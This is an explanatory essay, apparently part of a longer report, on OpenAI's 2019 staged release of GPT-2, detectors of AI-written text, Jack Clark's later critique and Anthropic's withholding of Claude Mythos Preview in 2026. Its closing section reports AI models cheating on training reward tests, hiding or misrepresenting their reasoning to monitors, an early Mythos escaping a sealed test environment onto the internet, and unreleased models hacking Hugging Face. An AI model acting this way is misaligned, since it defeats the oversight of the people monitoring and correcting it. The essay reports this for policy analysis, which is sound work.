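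The closest recent counterpart to the Cornell surveys is *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people. On average, participants rated machine-written and human-written fragments as equally likely to come from a person. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left few human-written ones for comparison, and the models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

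People who use language models heavily are an exception. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which five experienced users, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles. Paraphrasing the text to disguise it did not mislead them. Generated text evidently contains signs that experienced readers can recognize, but a small group of experts cannot check everything on a social network.

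### How good are detectors now?

The classifiers of 2019 now perform poorly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output on human passages and text from much newer models. Even with the threshold set to suit each genre, it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages as machine-written.

In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's own 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged only 1.7% of them. This is hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's result. Their classifier flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold, so the threshold cannot explain the gap. Perhaps the teams used different versions or read the scores differently. The detector also flagged posts from autism forums somewhat more often than posts from general ones,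 1.9% against 1.5%, so some groups may be falsely accused more often than others.

Detectors can also fail in some languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found five freely available detectors, including OpenAI's, useless on Kazakh text. One of the other four flagged 81% of the human-written passages as machine-generated.

Commercial detectors are far better, at least in English. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram, the best of the three they tested, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very few false alarms from Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on college application essays written before ChatGPT existed, as long as nobody treats a verdict of "mixed" authorship as an accusation.

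AI-written text still sometimes evades detection. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. When a model wrote from a simple prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of its passages. When the model was given five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, they missed 10 to 18% overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 4%.

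General-purpose models have now caught up with specialised detectors of AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One co-author works for Pangram, though the finding that a general model can match its product does not favour the company.

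With Gemini's error rates, the imaginary website would catch 9,700 of its 10,000 synthetic posts and wrongly flag about 100 human ones, so 99% of the flagged posts would be synthetic. That meets the standard OpenAI set in 2019. If the synthetic posts imitated a human style, more of them would get through, but no more human posts would be wrongly flagged. The estimate is fragile, though. The documents averaged about 750 words, much longer than a typical post, and Gemini also flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human. If all of those flags were mistakes and the same rate applied to the website, only about 66% of the flagged posts would be synthetic. Desai and colleagues point out that some of the articles may have come from newer models.

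OpenAI expected in 2019 that detection would get harder as models grew. Text written entirely by a model has so far become easier to detect, partly because larger models are good detectors. Text that a person drafts and a model polishes is harder to detect. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on a smaller sample, recognised AI prose in 81% of such cases, compared with 96% for fully AI-written text. Part of that gap arises because the researchers counted any text a model had edited as AI prose, even if the model had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold.

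## How has the approach fared since, and what does Clark now say of it?

In *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of his weekly newsletter, Clark compared OpenAI's predictions with what had happened in the five years since the staged release. By then he was at Anthropic, and he was hard on the decision he had helped to make.

Clark wrote that all four abuses OpenAI listed in February 2019 did occur, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. They had also done less damage than he expected, at least by 2024. He said the most disruptive use was mass-producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. Clark gave no figures for any of this, so his verdict is an informed impression.

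People who maintain free software later saw the low-grade text themselves. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of the Linux operating system, as saying that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong and rather funny, but that in early 2026 "the world switched". The reports had evidently become good enough to need attention, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Clark's finding that the harms were mild may well be right for the models of 2024, but extending it to later ones would be risky.

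### What Clark thought OpenAI got wrong

Clark's first complaint was that OpenAI had warned of some misuses without testing for them. For instance, it had said that people might use GPT-2 to impersonate others online, but had run no experiment on impersonation. He thought the comparison of synthetic and real news stories was more helpful. He presumably meant the Cornell surveys, which might have supported OpenAI's announcement but came months later.

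He also thought OpenAI's staff had generalised from themselves by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when very few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, had OpenAI's skill and money. In his view, misuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT made language models very easy to use. This is a little unfair to the 2019 report, in which Solaiman and colleagues expected serious misuse to begin when somebody built an easy-to-use interface.

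Clark argued more broadly that someone who understands a technology can often predict what people will do with it and still be badly wrong about when they will do it, on what scale and with how much harm. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict something now because of a risk they expect later.

Clark also suspected that the delay had backfired by provoking other groups into building and publishing similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. He thought fewer would have bothered if OpenAI had just released GPT-2. That explanation fits Connor Leahy better than the GROVER team or the Brown University students, who built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. A full release in February would have led to fewer replications, but it would not have reduced the number of copies, since anyone could have downloaded the original.

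### The falling cost of a GPT-2

Clark's last criticism applies to any attempt to keep a model scarce. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that cheaper computing and better methods had cut the cost to $250 by 2024. To be conservative, he doubled both figures, to $100,000 and $500. He concluded that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade.

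Doubling both figures isn't really conservative, because the ratio stays at 200. A sceptic would lower the first figure and raise the second. The fall from Aaron Gokaslan's estimate of under $10,000 for 2019 to Clark's $500 is at most twentyfold.

By Clark's numbers, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year, or by half every eight months. If it kept falling at that rate, the model that cost $500 in 2024 would cost about $60 by the middle of 2026. Nobody could have kept GPT-2 out of circulation for long. The falling cost is a much weaker argument against a short delay, though. Over six months, the same rate cuts the cost by only about 40%, and a drop from $50,000 to $30,000 would let few additional people afford it.

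### The policy conclusions Clark drew in 2024

The experience made Clark warier of ambitious regulation. The more a proposal rests on a feared future risk, he argued, the more power it tends to give a regulator, and governments rarely hand power back. He called policy "a ratchet". He was therefore increasingly at odds with several ideas then popular among people worried about AI:

- requiring a licence to develop AI systems
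- making it harder or more expensive to release large open-source models
- stopping AI development worldwide for a time
- creating new agencies whose rules would obstruct the release of AI systems

Clark cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning because he believed it had discouraged the building of reactors. He also expected that people who try to impose strict rules for the sake of a future others do not foresee would create opponents, much as OpenAI had done on a small scale in 2019.

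Most of these rules would have applied to Clark's employer, which is a reason to read him with some care, though licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors. He wrote that significant regulation might still become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, but he was unsure whether anyone had properly considered its drawbacks.

Clark preferred a few measures that would be useful however AI turned out. He was surest of public monitoring of AI's abilities and effects, which OpenAI had urged in its February 2019 post, although he admitted he had forgotten the passage. He had since pressed for more funding for NIST, the US standards agency, and for outside bodies to test companies' models. Monitoring also addresses his complaint about 2019, since governments with good measurements would have less need to rely on a company's imagination.

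### From published weights to controlled access

Few developers copied the practice of publishing a model family one size at a time. They changed what "release" meant instead. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the 2019 report, had moved to Hugging Face by the time she set out the options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
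|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system at each stage | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Enter prompts and see results on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 at its first release |
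| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | GPT-2 today |
| Fully open | All of this, and also examine the training data and code | BLOOM, built by over 1,000 researchers |

OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use a model without having its weights. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for abuse, limit how much anyone uses the model and reverse a release. According to The Decoder, the usual response to safety worries became testing a model, adding safeguards and then selling it.

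Solaiman found that developers had restricted access to language models more often since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be open, while large companies mostly kept their more powerful models closed. She did not claim GPT-2 caused the change, and it probably wasn't the main cause. Companies have a commercial reason not to give away an expensive product, and more large companies could now build such models.

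Controlled access also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can learn less from an API than from the weights, which was the GROVER team's objection in 2019, and the developer gains more power over who may use an important technology. The control can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

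In April 2026, Anthropic returned to withholding a model outright, this time Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into or crash a computer. In the system card, a document that describes a model and its test results, Anthropic wrote that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. The company had never before published a system card without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

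| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | The weights of the three larger models | All general access |
| Who got in early | Four research institutions | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations, later several hundred |
| Evidence of danger at the announcement | Sample texts and a list of possible abuses | A 244-page system card and examples of real software flaws |
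| What followed | The full weights, after nine months | A public model with safeguards, after about two months |

The two cases differ most in their evidence. The Decoder lists several of Anthropic's findings. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

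The early users also had a different job. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 to find out whether it was dangerous, while Anthropic's partners, in a scheme called Project Glasswing, used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company promised up to $100 million in free use. Software companies could use the extra time to fix known flaws in their products, whereas in 2019 nobody could say quite what the public should do with it.

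Anthropic released a public version on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Vetted security teams got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. This arrangement resembles staged release, except that the stages are different permissions for one model, and Anthropic did not release the weights of either version.

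Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2. The two-version arrangement outlasted the order. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal site mythos.one, dates the general release of a successor, Fable 5.1, to 1 September, with a less restricted version for vetted organisations.

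In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). According to a Chinese account of the statement, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), he was counting from February, when Anthropic had finished training a model of that class, and he said that many firms had used the time to strengthen their systems. Amodei was answering a critic who had accused Anthropic of caring only about winning the race to superintelligence, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. Four months is at the low end of Shevlane's estimate of how long staged release kept a model like GPT-2 from malicious users.

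### What Clark said about Mythos

Clark discussed the model on 13 April at a conference in Washington run by the news outlet Semafor. Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is not a special model." He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to publish the weights of equally capable ones "a year to a year and a half later".

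Here Clark claimed much less for withholding than OpenAI had in 2019. He treated the spread of the ability as certain and gave a rough date for it, which OpenAI could not do for GPT-2. The forecast also fits his cost arithmetic. If an ability soon becomes cheap, a developer can only delay its spread, and the sensible question is what people can fix in the meantime.

He also said that Anthropic had anticipated the problem. Earlier models had some skill at attacking software if researchers drew it out, so the staff expected the next large model to have it from the start. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that Anthropic was briefing the Trump administration on Mythos despite a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Clark said that "the government has to know about this stuff", and promised briefings on later models too. These briefings resemble the monitoring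 he had defended in 2024, except that the company chose what to disclose.

### Was it hype again?

After the June release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026) that Clark and both Amodei siblings had signed the GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of "running literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "scare, hype, release". By his account, Anthropic had frightened the press, its valuation had jumped, and two months later it was selling the model.

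Marcus is right about the incentive, and most of the evidence about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. But software flaws are much easier to check than predictions about propaganda, because researchers can test whether an exploit works. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that such warnings are a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was justified this time. Kroah-Hartman had noticed the jump in AI-written security reports independently of Anthropic, though this supports the general trend more than any claim about Mythos.

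Marcus also argued that the world had not ended, which proves as little as the quiet forums did in 2019. Anthropic had said in April that it meant to offer models of this class widely once it had suitable safeguards, and Fable 5 had safeguards, so the June release was not simply a reversal. It is fairer to ask whether two months was long enough to build good safeguards, but on that Marcus said only that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on".

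### Clark's brake pedal

By the summer of 2026 Clark wanted the world to be able to pause AI research if it chose, an idea he had been wary of two years earlier. In *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an episode of the BBC podcast The Interview, he compared the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. He wanted to build the brake so that society could have time to absorb the changes and still get the benefits in fields such as medicine. Anthropic was by then calling for a worldwide mechanism to slow the most advanced development, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. One of its concerns was recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI without human input, which Clark also discussed in June in Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026).

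Having the option to pause differs from pausing, and in 2024 Clark had left room for stronger measures if AI kept improving. But someone would need the power to impose a pause worldwide, and he had warned that governments do not give such powers back. His two positions are hard to reconcile without an account of who would hold that power and how they would lose it.

In September, Clark described the difficulty of slowing AI to Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. In a collective action problem, everyone may gain if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem with GPT-2 in 2019.

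### Models that may never be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees hold each view, but neither company disputed the account in the replies she quotes.

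In 2019, the fear was that strangers would misuse GPT-2, which could harm nobody while its weights sat unused on OpenAI's machines. Mills' sources describe models that are difficult to control even in internal tests. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards in training, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given them a misleading version of it. There was an earlier warning in April, when Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it got out.

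Some people want the companies to keep their best models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science. That would put the models near the closed end of Solaiman's scale and leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has. It also wouldn't stop a model from causing harm from inside the company, as unreleased models did when they hacked Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.
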